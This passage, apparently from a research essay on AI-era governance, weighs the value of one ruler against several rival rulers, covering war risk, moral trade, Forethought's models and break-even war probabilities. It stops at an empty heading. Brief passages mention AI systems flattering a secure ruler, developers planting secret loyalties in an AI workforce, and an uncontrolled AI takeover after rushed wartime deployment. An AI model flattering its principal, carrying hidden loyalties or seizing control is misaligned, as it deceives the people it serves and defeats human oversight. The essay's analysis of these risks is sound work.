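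Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use up more resources in such a war than it could hope to gain. He makes exceptions for attackers who hate the other side and for young civilisations that have not yet spread out, and he warns that he is not a physicist. Wiblin, in *War in space*, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. If so, a few million years of settlement could determine who owns most of the universe's resources forever. An early war would then destroy more of the future's value, because nobody could later correct the result.

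Rivals from Earth would also start much closer together than the galaxies Millidge considers. If they held neighbouring stars four light years apart, a missile at 90% of the speed of light would give at most about five months' warning, and the attacker's information about its target would be only eight years old when the missile hit. Within one solar system, the delays would be minutes or hours. Gwern argues in *Colder war* that war in space rewards a first strike. This could be true of the first decades of settlement even if Millidge is right about the distant future.

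*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that destruction will eventually defeat defence at any distance. Its examples include self-replicating machines that hunt down settlements, and vacuum decay, which Forethought also mentions. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, and nobody could stop it. The essay gives a 50% chance that it is possible. A single settlement could start such a disaster, and a spreading civilisation would have many settlements. If 100,000 settlements each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting one, the chance of disaster within 10,000 years would be about 63%.

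This argument is weakest in its assumption of independence. Rulers could send AI monitors with every group of settlers to enforce a ban on such weapons, and all the rulers would have a strong interest in doing so. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* adds that ships flying apart at nearly the speed of light might escape any disaster behind them. Some descendants would then survive, though most of the future's value could still be lost.

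### Suffering and threats

Extinction would reduce the value of the future to zero, and some outcomes could be worse. A ruler might threaten a rival by programming machines to torment captives, or to create conscious minds and make them suffer, if the rival refuses a demand. The machines would carry out the threat even if the ruler regretted making it.

The loss depends heavily on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. Suppose a ruler uses 1% of all resources to cause suffering, while the rest of the future is as good as possible. If suffering counts as much as an equal amount of happiness, the value of the future falls from 100% to 98%, because those resources do harm instead of good. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the value falls to −1%, which is slightly worse than an empty universe.

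Nobody has good evidence about how likely this is. Armies have starved besieged cities to make them surrender, so rulers sometimes use suffering as a weapon, but there is no historical case of a machine that could not relent. The philosopher Phil Torres has argued that settling space would lead to endless conflict, with settlements that could neither trust nor govern each other. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this argument largely flawed but agrees that any plan for settling space should consider the risk of vast suffering.

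Threats can also reduce the value of the future when the victim gives in. A ruler who cares about everyone would give up resources to protect almost anyone, while a callous ruler cares about less that others could threaten. Over time, resources could pass from kinder rulers to more ruthless ones, even if no one carries out a threat.

### A victor in a damaged world

Many wars between rulers would leave at least one ruler alive and able to rebuild. If one ruler wins outright, the result is rule by one, but with more people killed and more destroyed. We should therefore count as damage from the war only how much worse this outcome is than having had one ruler from the start.

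The invented figures used earlier put the future's value at 60% with several rulers at peace, 40% with one ruler and 10% after a war. The last figure is very low if most wars have a surviving victor. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of ending civilisation for good, a 70% chance of leaving a single victor and a future worth 35%, and a 20% chance of ending in a lasting truce worth 50%. The average is then 0.7 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 34.5%, which is 25.5 points worse than peace but only 5.5 points worse than one ruler from the start.

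War may favour worse rulers, which would make the victor's future worth less than 40% on average. If one ruler's sole rule would be worth 60% and another's 20%, and each were equally likely to win, the average would be 40%. If the worse ruler had a 70% chance of winning, it would be 32%. A ruler who is willing to strike first and to sacrifice other people has some advantages in a war. But a ruler whom others trust can find allies more easily, and this could decide a war among five factions. Having one ruler from the start may not avoid the problem either, because a person who seizes sole power in a coup may be just as ruthless as one who wins it in a war.

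War could also lead to a takeover by an AI that nobody controls. A ruler who is losing has a strong reason to use a new system before anyone has tested it properly, and to let it command weapons because humans react too slowly. Suppose a victor who keeps control of the AI would achieve 40% of the future's potential value, and an AI takeover would achieve none. If haste raised the chance of a takeover from 10% to 30%, the expected value would fall from 36% to 28%. That eight-point loss is larger than the loss from a 5% chance of extinction or permanent collapse.

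The danger could continue after the fighting stopped. Survivors might be more hostile and afraid, and therefore rush to build more powerful AI than their enemies. Or the war might make them more careful with dangerous technology. Caution seems more likely if the war began with an accident that both sides regretted than if one side had planned it.

### How often great powers have fought

Rivals who agree to a truce, like rivals who have never fought, could still go to war in any later year. Great powers used to fight each other often. The political scientist Jack Levy counted 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with a great power on each side, or about one every seven and a half years. Most were far smaller than the world wars. No two great powers have fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War ended in 1953.

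Steven Pinker and others see the peace since 1945 as part of a long decline in violence. Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no general downward trend in either how readily states go to war or how deadly their wars become. A peace this long could also be luck. There were two world wars in the 130 years after 1815, which suggests a chance of about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of no third world war between 1945 and 2026 would be 28%. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from the earlier pattern.

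This shows that the record is too short to prove a decline, though there may have been one. Nuclear weapons give leaders a good reason to avoid great-power war that they did not have in 1914. Stephen Clare reviewed the dispute in *How likely is World War III?* (2022) and thought the danger had probably fallen since 1945 but was still uncomfortably high.

In a survey the Atlantic Council published in 2025, about 40% of the experts expected another world war within ten years, though this does not mean that they put its probability at 40%. The nuclear forecasts from the 2022 tournament imply a lower annual risk, about 0.1% for the specialists and 0.05% for the other forecasters, because they cover only wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity. These figures are weak evidence about rulers with automated armies and no voters, but based on them, an annual risk between 0.1% and 1% seems a reasonable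 place to start.

### The risk over centuries

A small annual risk of war becomes a large one over time if it never falls. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 years, it is about 0.005%. On a linear view, even 10,000 years is a tiny part of the future, so several rulers with a constant risk of war would almost certainly fight before most of the future's value had been realised.

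A higher starting risk of war can be much less dangerous overall if it falls quickly. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The annual risks then add up to about 20 percentage points over all time, half of them in the first ten years, and the chance that war never comes is about 82%. If the risk halves only every 50 years, that chance is about 37%.

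The risk of war can fall every year and still fall too slowly for peace to last. If the chance of war is 1 in 101 in the first year, 1 in 102 in the second, 1 in 103 in the third and so on, the chance of unbroken peace drops to 10% after 900 years and keeps shrinking towards zero. It also shrinks towards zero if the risk falls quickly and then stays at 0.01% a year, because peace then has only about a 37% chance of surviving each further 10,000 years.

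These calculations estimate the chance of war, but most wars would not destroy all of the future's value. A war that left only one ruler would also end the danger of another war, unless that ruler's realm later split. So the 0.005% figure is the chance that several rulers stay at peace for 10,000 years if nothing makes war less likely, not the chance that their future turns out well.

The philosopher David Thorstad has made a related argument about existential risks in general. As *Space settlement and the time of perils* explains it, if such risks stay high, preventing one gains little, because another will probably destroy us later. The exception is a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls sharply, but Thorstad doubts that we are in one. In the case of rulers with advanced AI, there are some specific reasons to expect the risk to fall.

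Technology may eventually stop changing, and Hanson and Millidge both assume that it does. If there were nothing important left to discover, no breakthrough could upset the balance of power, which would remove one of the main motives for preventive war. Rulers would also have time to learn which weapons worked and to agree on who would win a war. But the years just before technology stopped changing could be especially dangerous, because AI might produce many breakthroughs in quick succession.

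Binding agreements could reduce the risk sooner, if rulers found a way to prevent their successors from undoing them. In the extreme case, the rulers might create a common authority strong enough to stop any of them from attacking. They would then no longer be rivals, though they could still hold different values and run their own territories. Such an authority might become a tyrant, so the rulers would need a way to limit its power without regaining the means to fight each other.

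Distance could also lower the risk of war if defence has the advantage between the stars. But it would make cheating harder to detect, and people would form more independent groups as they spread out. The expansion of the universe will cut our galaxy and its neighbours off from the rest of the universe, but only in about 100 to 150 billion years. If the annual risk of war is to fall fast enough for several rulers to stay at peace, most of the fall must come in the first few centuries, while they are still close enough to inspect and attack each other.

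## What several rulers could achieve that one would not

Even if several rulers stay at peace forever, the future may be no better than it would have been under one of them. The pluralism benefit is the gain in expected future value from having several rulers at peace instead of one. In the first invented example, it was 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points. Whether the real benefit is close to that large depends on what several rulers would do with the world's resources that one ruler would not.

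### More chances of a good ruler

The simplest argument for having several rulers instead of one is that a group is more likely to include someone good. Suppose one person in ten would use resources in the best way, and everyone else would produce nothing of value. A single ruler picked at random has a 10% chance of being good, while the chance that at least one of five is good is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

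But if the five have equal shares, each good ruler controls only a fifth of the resources. The chance of exactly one good ruler is about 33%, the chance of two is about 7%, and the chance of three or more is below 1%. On average, good rulers control 10% of resources, the same as with one ruler. If value is proportional to resources, the expected value is also the same, so the pluralism benefit is zero.

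A commenter on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) pointed out that having fewer rulers only makes the outcome more variable, and MacAskill agreed. This lowers the expected value only if the first resources to reach good rulers achieve more than later ones do. For example, if value were the square root of the share of resources held by good rulers, one good ruler among five would achieve 45% of the possible value with 20% of the resources. If each ruler independently had a 10% chance of being good, the expected value would then be about 20% with five rulers and 10% with one. If value were instead proportional to that share, we would need some other reason to expect a good ruler with a fifth of the resources to achieve more than a fifth of the value.

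### Trade between rulers who want different things

Moral trade might let several rulers achieve something that one would not. In a moral trade, parties with different values each give up what matters less to them for what matters more. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poor people. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

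People with opposite aims can also trade. In another of Ord's examples, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Two rulers who spent heavily on blocking each other's projects could make the same kind of deal.

The gains could be much larger in space. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one group wants the Milky Way to be a pleasant home for humans and another wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Rulers might also trade because some want resources sooner than others or are more willing to take risks.

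If the other four rulers all had modest wants like these, one good ruler could trade a fifth of the resources for nearly everything that matters on a linear view. The expected value would then be close to 41% with five rulers, compared with 10% with one.

Trade achieves much less if the other rulers also want as many galaxies as they can get. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers two such rulers with a galaxy each, one of whom values pleasure and the other freedom. Even if they could design a society that was almost perfect by both standards, trade would only double what each ruler had without it. Five rulers could each get up to five times as much, but only if one kind of society was almost perfect by all five standards. Rulers with similar values may have the least to trade. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who both care about worship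 but disagree about which god. Either could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist.

Moral trade also has problems that ordinary trade mostly avoids. Ord points out that Victoria needs to know both that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped anyway. Someone might also start eating meat in the hope that others would pay them to stop. If a ruler built a weapon or started a cruel industry for the same reason, that would be close to extortion.

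A trade can also make the world worse by the standards of people who take no part in it. Ord thinks this harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. His view is less reassuring when only five rulers trade, because most people's values may go unrepresented. If none of the five cared about digital minds, they could all gain from a deal that treated such minds terribly.

### Goods that every ruler values a little

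Rulers who all want as much as possible may still agree to create something that each of them values slightly. Forethought calls this a moral public good. In its example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy filled with copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing societies, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. If they act separately, they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing societies instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for them than one galaxy of copies.

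The gain depends on how many people take part. Suppose each of N people values the shared good m times as much as their own project, where m is less than 1. They all benefit from funding it together only if N × m is more than 1. A single ruler would therefore fund only their own project, while five rulers would fund the shared good if each valued it more than a fifth as much.

Suppose the five own 20 units of resources each, and m is 0.3. If they all fund their own projects, each gets a value of 20. If they all fund the shared good, each gets 0.3 × 100 = 30. But a ruler who funds their own project while the other four fund the shared good gets 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44, so each has a reason to cheat. If m is 0.1, each gets only 10 when they all fund the shared good, which is less than the 20 they get from their own projects, so they have no reason to make a deal.

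Governments usually deal with free riding on shared goods by taxing everyone, but nobody can tax rival rulers. The rulers could instead sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody could get the shared good without contributing. Forethought considers such contracts too fragile for large groups, because a single refusal voids them. If each person had an independent 99% chance of signing, a contract among a thousand people would almost certainly fail, but one among five would succeed about 95% of the time. Fewer rulers could therefore agree more easily, but they would also gain less from agreeing.

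Some of the rulers might also prefer a narrower deal. If three of the five shared a religion and valued its monuments half as much as their own projects, building monuments together would be worth 1.5 times as much to them as working alone. If all five worked together on a good they valued a quarter as much as their own projects, it would be worth only 1.25 times as much to them as working alone. A good that everyone values also may not be the best one. Forethought mentions that people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave huge regions of space empty.

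One ruler may even fund more of the shared good than five would. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each ruler wants 10 for private purposes and cares only slightly about the shared good. A single ruler would spend the remaining 90 on the shared good, while five rulers would have only 50 left to spend on it. Having several rulers is therefore most useful if their private wants have no limit and they can still make a deal.

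More speculatively, a single ruler might cooperate with distant beings he or she could never meet. If those beings reason in similar ways to the ruler, the ruler might treat his or her own generosity as evidence that they will be generous too. Forethought thinks this could give even a dictator a strong reason to fund shared goods, but only if the dictator accepts a disputed theory of rational choice. If the dictator did accept it, having several rulers would add less.

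### Criticism, variety and mistakes

Several rulers might also improve each other's values. A dictator who depends on nobody may hear only from flatterers, including AI systems that have learned to please, while rulers of equal power can safely disagree with each other. If one person in ten would rule well alone, but arguing with equals raised this to 15%, the expected value with five rulers would rise from 10% to 15% even without trade. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from going from one powerholder (anyone with a real share in deciding how the world uses its resources) to between ten and a hundred, as long as they talk to each other.

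A powerholder could also develop a rare moral view that contains something the others have missed. Forethought thinks that additional powerholders add little in this respect once one of them uses AI systems to build the best case for every known moral view and invent millions of new ones. It guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so adding powerholders would keep helping until there were about 10,000.

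The benefit of pluralism would be small if a single ruler with superintelligent advisers would work out what is right and do it, as some people believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a ruler would. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that a ruler would refuse to learn it or act on it. If there isn't, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions, however long they think. In that case, criticism from equals might make rulers more thoughtful without making them agree.

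Several rulers might also be better because repeating the same thing adds less and less value. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by MacAskill, argues that a universe full of identical blissful lives would be worse than one with many different kinds of excellent life. He compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel with a small lamp at each point. Each good experience brightens its own part of the wheel, but further similar experiences add less and less light.

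As a rough illustration, suppose the value of a way of life is the square root of the share of resources devoted to it. One ruler who put everything into a single way of life would achieve a value of 1. Five rulers who each put a fifth into a different one would achieve 5 × √0.2, or about 2.2. This assumes that all five ways of life are good and that a single ruler would not choose variety, although one who accepted MacAskill's view would. MacAskill treats bad experiences the same way, so on his view five different kinds of misery would be worse than the same amount of one kind.

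Finally, with several rulers, one person's mistake need not ruin everything. Suppose each ruler has an independent 30% chance of a moral error that makes everything they control worthless. The chance of losing everything is 30% with one ruler but only 0.2% with five. The average loss is still 30%, so dividing control doesn't by itself help on a linear view. But rulers who made the mistake could see that others had done better. If half of them then corrected it, the average loss would fall to about 15%.

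Independence is harmful if one ruler's mistake can destroy what everyone has. If each ruler has a 30% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one of five does is 83%. Moorhouse similarly replies to the commenter that having more rulers might increase the bad things as well as the good, and that bad things usually count more heavily on views where extra good counts for less and less.

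### Forethought's model

Forethought's moral diversity essay, published in April 2026, combines some of these ideas in a model with three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who seek the good of all beings, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing life. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched empty space. "Easygoers" want a good life in or near the Milky Way and do not care much about the rest of the universe.

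In the auction of space resources described earlier, bodhisattvas and competitors divide the distant galaxies. If there are B bodhisattvas and R competitors, and the average bodhisattva has the same resources as the average competitor, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value. With one bodhisattva and one competitor, it achieves half, however many easygoers there are. If there are no bodhisattvas, the value is zero.

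Let p be the chance that a random powerholder is a bodhisattva, and q the chance that they are a competitor. With N powerholders, the expected value is p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ], where the second factor is the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a competitor. If p and q are both 10%, the expected value is 10% with one powerholder and 34% with five. If both are one in 10,000, as in Forethought's illustration, it is 0.01% with one, 0.05% with five and 43% with 10,000. In both examples it can't exceed 50%, because the two types are equally common.

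Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses. It guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those have the right moral intuitions to start from. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought thinks competitors may be about as common.

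It then adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might want to expand through space as fast as possible, however much that wastes, or might try to win concessions by threatening to destroy the universe. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer.

The table shows what these assumptions imply if each tenfold step within a range is equally likely and competitors are exactly as common as bodhisattvas:

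| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Chance of a destroyer | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.005% | 6% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 9% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 56% | 22% |

Forethought finds that adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 if there are destroyers, and up to between 100,000 and a million if there are none. Its model of shared goods also favours up to about a million, on the assumption that people may value the shared good as little as a millionth as much as their own projects. Forethought doubts that one person could destroy so much alone, so it gives less weight to the case with destroyers and puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000 to 1,000,000.

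The paper's best guess is that the optimal number of powerholders is higher than its models imply, because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the chance that people who seize power are worse than average. A view of value with diminishing returns would probably also favour more powerholders.

### From one ruler to five

On these assumptions, going from one ruler to five triples the expected value of the future, from about 2% to about 6%. This is only about a tenth of the gain from going from one powerholder to a million if there are no destroyers. The result is similar for shared goods. If m is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between a millionth and 1, a single ruler never funds the shared good, and five rulers have about a 12% chance of valuing it enough to fund it together.

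Forethought's optimum also refers to the number of powerholders, who need not be rivals. A million people could share power under one government that taxed them to pay for shared goods, and would have no rival to fight. Forethought prefers something like this to a world of many independent powers. Similarly, two democracies might represent millions of powerholders, compared with only five for five factions each ruled by a dictator. Much of the benefit of pluralism might therefore come from sharing power within each ruler's territory.

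The benefit of five rulers would be smaller if they thought alike, as people who seize power together probably would. If five colleagues had identical values, the chance that at least one was good would be 10%, not 41%. Forethought suggests that power shared between a group from an AI company and a group from a government would be better than power held by either group alone. Even if the rulers think differently, each may be less likely than a random person to rule well. If only one in 50 of the people who seize power would rule well, five of them would have about a 10% chance of including a good ruler, the same as one person picked at random from the whole population in the first example.

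The rates of bodhisattvas and competitors matter even more than the number of rulers. If bodhisattvas were one in 10,000 and competitors one in ten, no number of rulers could raise the expected value above 0.1%. *Convergence and Compromise* is less optimistic about these rates than the model. It predicts that great wealth and long reflection will give many more people linear aims, including selfish ones. As a rough guess, if one person in 1,000 has altruistic aims, altruists would make up about one in 100 of those with linear aims. The limit would then be about 1% instead of 50%, even if every altruist had the right values. MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will have 5–10% of the value of the best possible one, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering.

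The model may also underestimate how much value a single easygoing ruler would achieve. It gives no value to a future with only easygoers, on the assumption that none of them would use the distant galaxies well. But an easygoer who had everything they wanted and cared even slightly about other people might use the rest of the universe to benefit them, or give it to someone who would. If half of all easygoers would do this well, a single ruler would achieve close to 50% of the possible value, and adding four more rulers could gain much less than in the model.

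Forethought acknowledges that moral diversity makes conflict more likely, but its model includes only lone destroyers, not wars between rulers who would all prefer peace. The model also relies on an auction, so someone must enforce the winners' claims. If rulers could not trust each other to honour such deals, each might keep a fifth of everything. In the first example, the expected value with five rulers would then fall from about 41% to 10%, the same as with one ruler.

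## Does the risk of war outweigh the benefits of several rulers?

If several rulers at peace would achieve more than one ruler would, some risk of war among them can be worth accepting. How much risk depends on how much more they would achieve and how much a war would destroy. The break-even war probability is the chance of war at which the future has the same expected value under several rulers as under one.

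### The break-even formula

Let V1 be the future value with one ruler, Vn the value with several rulers at peace, and W the value after a war among them. If q is the chance that they ever fight, several rulers have an expected value of (1 − q)Vn + qW. This is greater than V1 when

q < (Vn − V1)/(Vn − W)

Three sets of invented values give very different answers:

| One ruler (V1) | Several at peace (Vn) | After a war (W) | Break-even war probability |
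|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 20% | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| 20% | 22% | 0% | 9% |

Choosing several rulers over one gains Vn − V1 if they stay at peace and loses V1 − W if they fight. If peace would gain 10 points and war would lose 20, several rulers are the better choice when peace is more than twice as likely as war. If war would lose only 5 points, they are the better choice unless war is more than twice as likely as peace. If peace would gain only 2 points and war would lose 20, peace must be more than ten times as likely as war.

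If a war would destroy everything, the risk worth accepting depends only on the ratio of the future's expected value with several rulers (Vn) to its expected value with one (V1). In Forethought's model, going from one ruler to five raised the expected value from about 2% to about 6%. Five rulers would then be better than one unless the chance of a totally destructive war was above 67%, though both values are low. But if the five were like-minded colleagues who added nothing to each other's values, no risk of war would be worth accepting.

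The value left after a war can matter just as much. With the earlier figures of 60% for peace and 40% for one ruler, the break-even probability of war is 40% if a war leaves 10%. It rises to 78% if a war leaves 34.5% because it usually ends with a victor who can rebuild. If a war left more value than one ruler would have achieved, several rulers would be better even if war were certain. If a war instead filled the future with so much suffering that W was −100%, the break-even probability would be about 8% with V1 at 20% and Vn at 30%.

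Someone who is unsure how destructive a war would be should average the possible values of W, not the break-even probabilities. If W is equally likely to be 0% or 15%, the average is 7.5%, which gives a break-even probability of 44%. Averaging the break-even probabilities for those two values, 33% and 67%, would give 50%, which is too high.

The break-even probability of war is most sensitive to V1, the value of sole rule. If V1 is 20%, Vn is 30% and W is 0%, the break-even probability is 33%. Raising W by five points increases it to 40%, and raising Vn by five points increases it to 43%. Lowering V1 by five points increases it to 50%, because peace among several rulers is then a larger improvement over sole rule, and war is a smaller loss.

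The chance of war, q, covers the whole future, not just the next few decades. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, as in the earlier example, q is about 18%, and several rulers are better in the first two rows of the table but not in the last. If the risk halves only every 50 years, q is about 63%, and several rulers are better only if a war would leave 15%.

### Wars on the way to sole rule

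A single ruler may have to defeat the others to take power, which the discussion so far has ignored. A war to unite the world can be as destructive as a war between rulers who intend to coexist.

Suppose the transition to sole rule has a probability r of involving a war, and that this war would also leave a value of W. The expected value of one ruler is then (1 − r)V1 + rW. With V1 = 20%, W = 0% and r = 25%, this is 15%. If several rulers at peace would achieve 30%, the break-even probability of war among them rises from 33% to 50%. If they would achieve only 22%, it rises from 9% to 32%. When the pluralism benefit is small, the risk of war during the transition can matter more than the benefit itself. If war is at least as likely during the transition as it is among several rulers, several rulers are better however small the benefit.

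A ruler might be able to win without a war. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. If its AI quickly became superintelligent, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. But other countries might see this coming and respond by stealing the AI, taking less care over safety to catch up, or launching strikes.

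The leading project may also feel it has to act quickly. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control AGI will probably try to stop others from getting it, even if the attempt is risky. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours several powers, but one counterargument it lists is that the United States has an advantage it may soon lose. If an attempt to stop rivals failed, the world could still end up with several rulers, and each would have new evidence that the others might attack.

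One argument for sole rule is that the risk of war in establishing it is temporary, while rivals can fight in any year. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 25% in about 290 years. An advocate of sole rule could therefore accept a 25% chance of war now to avoid a much larger total risk later. This argument fails if the rivals could quickly reduce their risk of war, or if the sole ruler's realm would later break apart.

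### Succession and revolt

When a sole ruler dies, the people around them may fight over who rules next. After Alexander the Great died without a clear heir in 323 BC, his generals fought over his empire for about forty years. If each succession had a 5% chance of causing a civil war and a new ruler took over every 30 years, the chance of at least one civil war in 1,000 years would be about 82%. Medicine that kept one ruler alive for the whole period would prevent nearly all of these successions, but the ruler could still be assassinated or overthrown.

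The ruler could tell the AI workforce to obey a chosen heir as soon as the ruler died. This would make it harder for anyone else to seize power, but would give the heir a reason to want the ruler dead. If the ruler kept the choice secret, several people might each believe they were the heir.

A popular uprising would have little chance against an automated army. The greater danger comes from people with access to the AI, such as a developer who has given it the secret loyalties that Forethought describes. A completely successful plot would still leave one ruler, but one that won over only half the army would leave two rivals with no border between them and their weapons mixed together in the same cities.

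Suppose one ruler would achieve 20% if nobody challenged them, and there is a 10% chance of a civil war that leaves nothing. V1 is then 18%, and the break-even probability in the first example rises from 33% to 40%. Several rulers face succession struggles too, and five realms have more successions than one. A struggle inside one of five realms might destroy only a fifth of the total, but it could also tempt the neighbours to attack while that realm was weak.

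### Would secure power make a ruler better?

The case for sole rule is much stronger if rulers become better people when their power is secure. Past tyrants lived in fear because losing power could mean death for them and their families. They also needed other people's labour and land, and their advisers had good reason to lie. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat production. Officials met the target partly by slaughtering breeding and dairy herds, which ruined later production.

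A sole ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rival to fear, no need for anyone's labour and an adviser able to tell the truth. Such a ruler could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. On this view, most people care at least a little about others, so they would be generous when it required so little sacrifice, and centuries of safe reflection would improve them further. Several rulers would still have rivals to fear, so they would keep the habits that made earlier rulers cruel.

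Opponents of sole rule point to Leopold II, king of Belgium and personal owner of the Congo. Belgians, who had a parliament and courts, lived fairly well under him, while his agents in the Congo killed and maimed people to collect rubber. This suggests that how a ruler treats people depends on how much power those people have to resist. The reply is that Leopold needed people to collect rubber, whereas a ruler with machines would not. But settlers in North America did not need Native Americans' labour either, and still drove them off their land. A ruler who needs nothing from people might also prefer to fill the world with new creatures that he or she likes better.

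A ruler whose power is secure may not want an honest adviser, and an obedient AI would flatter if told to. Comfort may make people complacent instead of wiser, since they often rethink their values only when something has gone wrong. Nobody has ever held power this secure, so historical evidence cannot settle whether it would make a ruler wiser. That is plausible for a ruler who already wants to be good, but much less so for one who enjoys domination.

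Even a small chance of a very cruel ruler can greatly raise the break-even probability of war. Suppose secure power would usually raise V1 from 20% to 28%, while several rulers at peace would achieve 30%. With W at zero, the break-even probability is 7%. If there is also a 5% chance that the single ruler is a sadist who makes the future worth −100%, V1 falls to about 22% and the break-even probability rises to 28%. This assumes that several rulers would restrain a sadist among them. If five rulers each did as they liked with a fifth of the resources, they would on average cause as much suffering as one.

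Rivalry could also make having several rulers worse, even without war. Suppose one ruler reinvests everything and grows by 50% a year, while another spends a tenth of that investment on its people and grows by 45%. If they start equal, the first will be about twice as large after 20 years. The kinder ruler may have to become less kind or accept a weaker position. This pressure lowers Vn, so the comparison should use the value of an armed peace rather than an ideal one.

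Some opponents of sole rule want to spread power much further, so that ordinary people have strong AI of their own. India suffered repeated famines under British rule and has had none on that scale since independence. Independence gave Indians elections and a government that answered to them rather than a set of rival armies, so the example supports sharing power within a territory more than having several rulers.

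### More rulers and more possible wars

Two rulers form one pair that could go to war, five form 10 pairs and ten form 45. In general, n rulers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair had an independent 2% chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 2% with two rulers, 18% with five and 60% with ten.

But a war between two of ten rulers might leave the other eight unharmed. If each war destroyed only the two realms that fought it, the average loss would be about 2% of the total with two rulers, 8% with five and 18% with ten (ignoring the small chance that the same realm is in two wars). The loss still grows with the number of rulers because each has more possible enemies. If the weapons caused a global famine or a pandemic, even a war between the rulers of two small realms could ruin everyone.

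However, the chance of war between any two rulers may change as the number of rulers grows. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) argues that more great powers bring more stability, based on how much the powers deal with one another. A ruler with four rivals can give each only a quarter of its attention, and may need today's opponent as an ally tomorrow. If this cut each pair's chance of war from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one war among five rulers would be about 5%, and the average loss would be the same 2% as with two rulers. A ruler with a vast AI workforce may not be short of attention, though, so this reason for peace could weaken.

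Extra rulers can also remove the deals that would satisfy everyone. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) models three states that disagree about a policy that will apply to them all. In the model, the states know each other's strength and any agreement will hold, so neither private information nor a commitment problem can cause a war.

Suppose three equally strong rulers, A, B and C, must set a common speed limit for AI development, on a scale from 0 to 100. A wants 0, B wants 20 and C wants 100, and whoever wins a war sets the limit. Each ruler's loss is the distance between the limit and the one it wants, plus the harm it suffers in any war it fights. That harm is 5 for A, 20 for B and 32 for C.

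If A attacks B, the limit will end up at 0 or 20, so A expects to lose 15, with 10 from the outcome and 5 from the fighting. A will therefore attack B if the agreed limit is above 15. If C attacks A, the limit will end up at 0 or 100, so C expects to lose 82, with 50 from the outcome and 32 from the fighting. C will therefore attack A if the agreed limit is below 18. Every possible limit is above 15 or below 18, so A or C will always attack. With these losses from fighting, the third ruler prefers to stay out.

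A third ruler can also prevent war. If each ruler lost only 10 by fighting, whoever was left out of a war would gain by joining it. An attacker would then expect a three-way war, in which each ruler had a one-in-three chance of winning. A would now accept any limit up to 50, C would accept any limit of 30 or more, and all three would prefer a limit of 40 to war. In this case, war is less likely when the losses from fighting are smaller, because a ruler's threat to join is believable only if that ruler would gain by joining.

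Gallop finds that this problem arises when rulers bargain over shared policies, not when they divide a good. If the three were dividing territory, some split would always be better for all of them than war. In Jackson and Morelli's example, three countries could not settle on a split, but any two of them could join forces and take everything from the third. The rulers might therefore agree on borders in space and still fight over rules meant to apply everywhere, such as how anyone may treat digital minds.

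In the historical data that Gallop cites, 15% of military disputes involving more than two states became wars, compared with 2% of disputes between two. Outsiders are more likely to join a dispute that is already serious, so this difference does not show that the extra states caused the wars.

Wars can also spread. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a state with an enemy on either side, and finds that uncertainty about one enemy can lead to war with both. The second enemy may join in because it fears what the winner will do next, or the state in the middle may attack one enemy early to be stronger against the other. Similarly, if there were five factions, a secret breakthrough by one could start a war between two others, even if those two knew each other's strength exactly.

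### Coalitions against an aggressor

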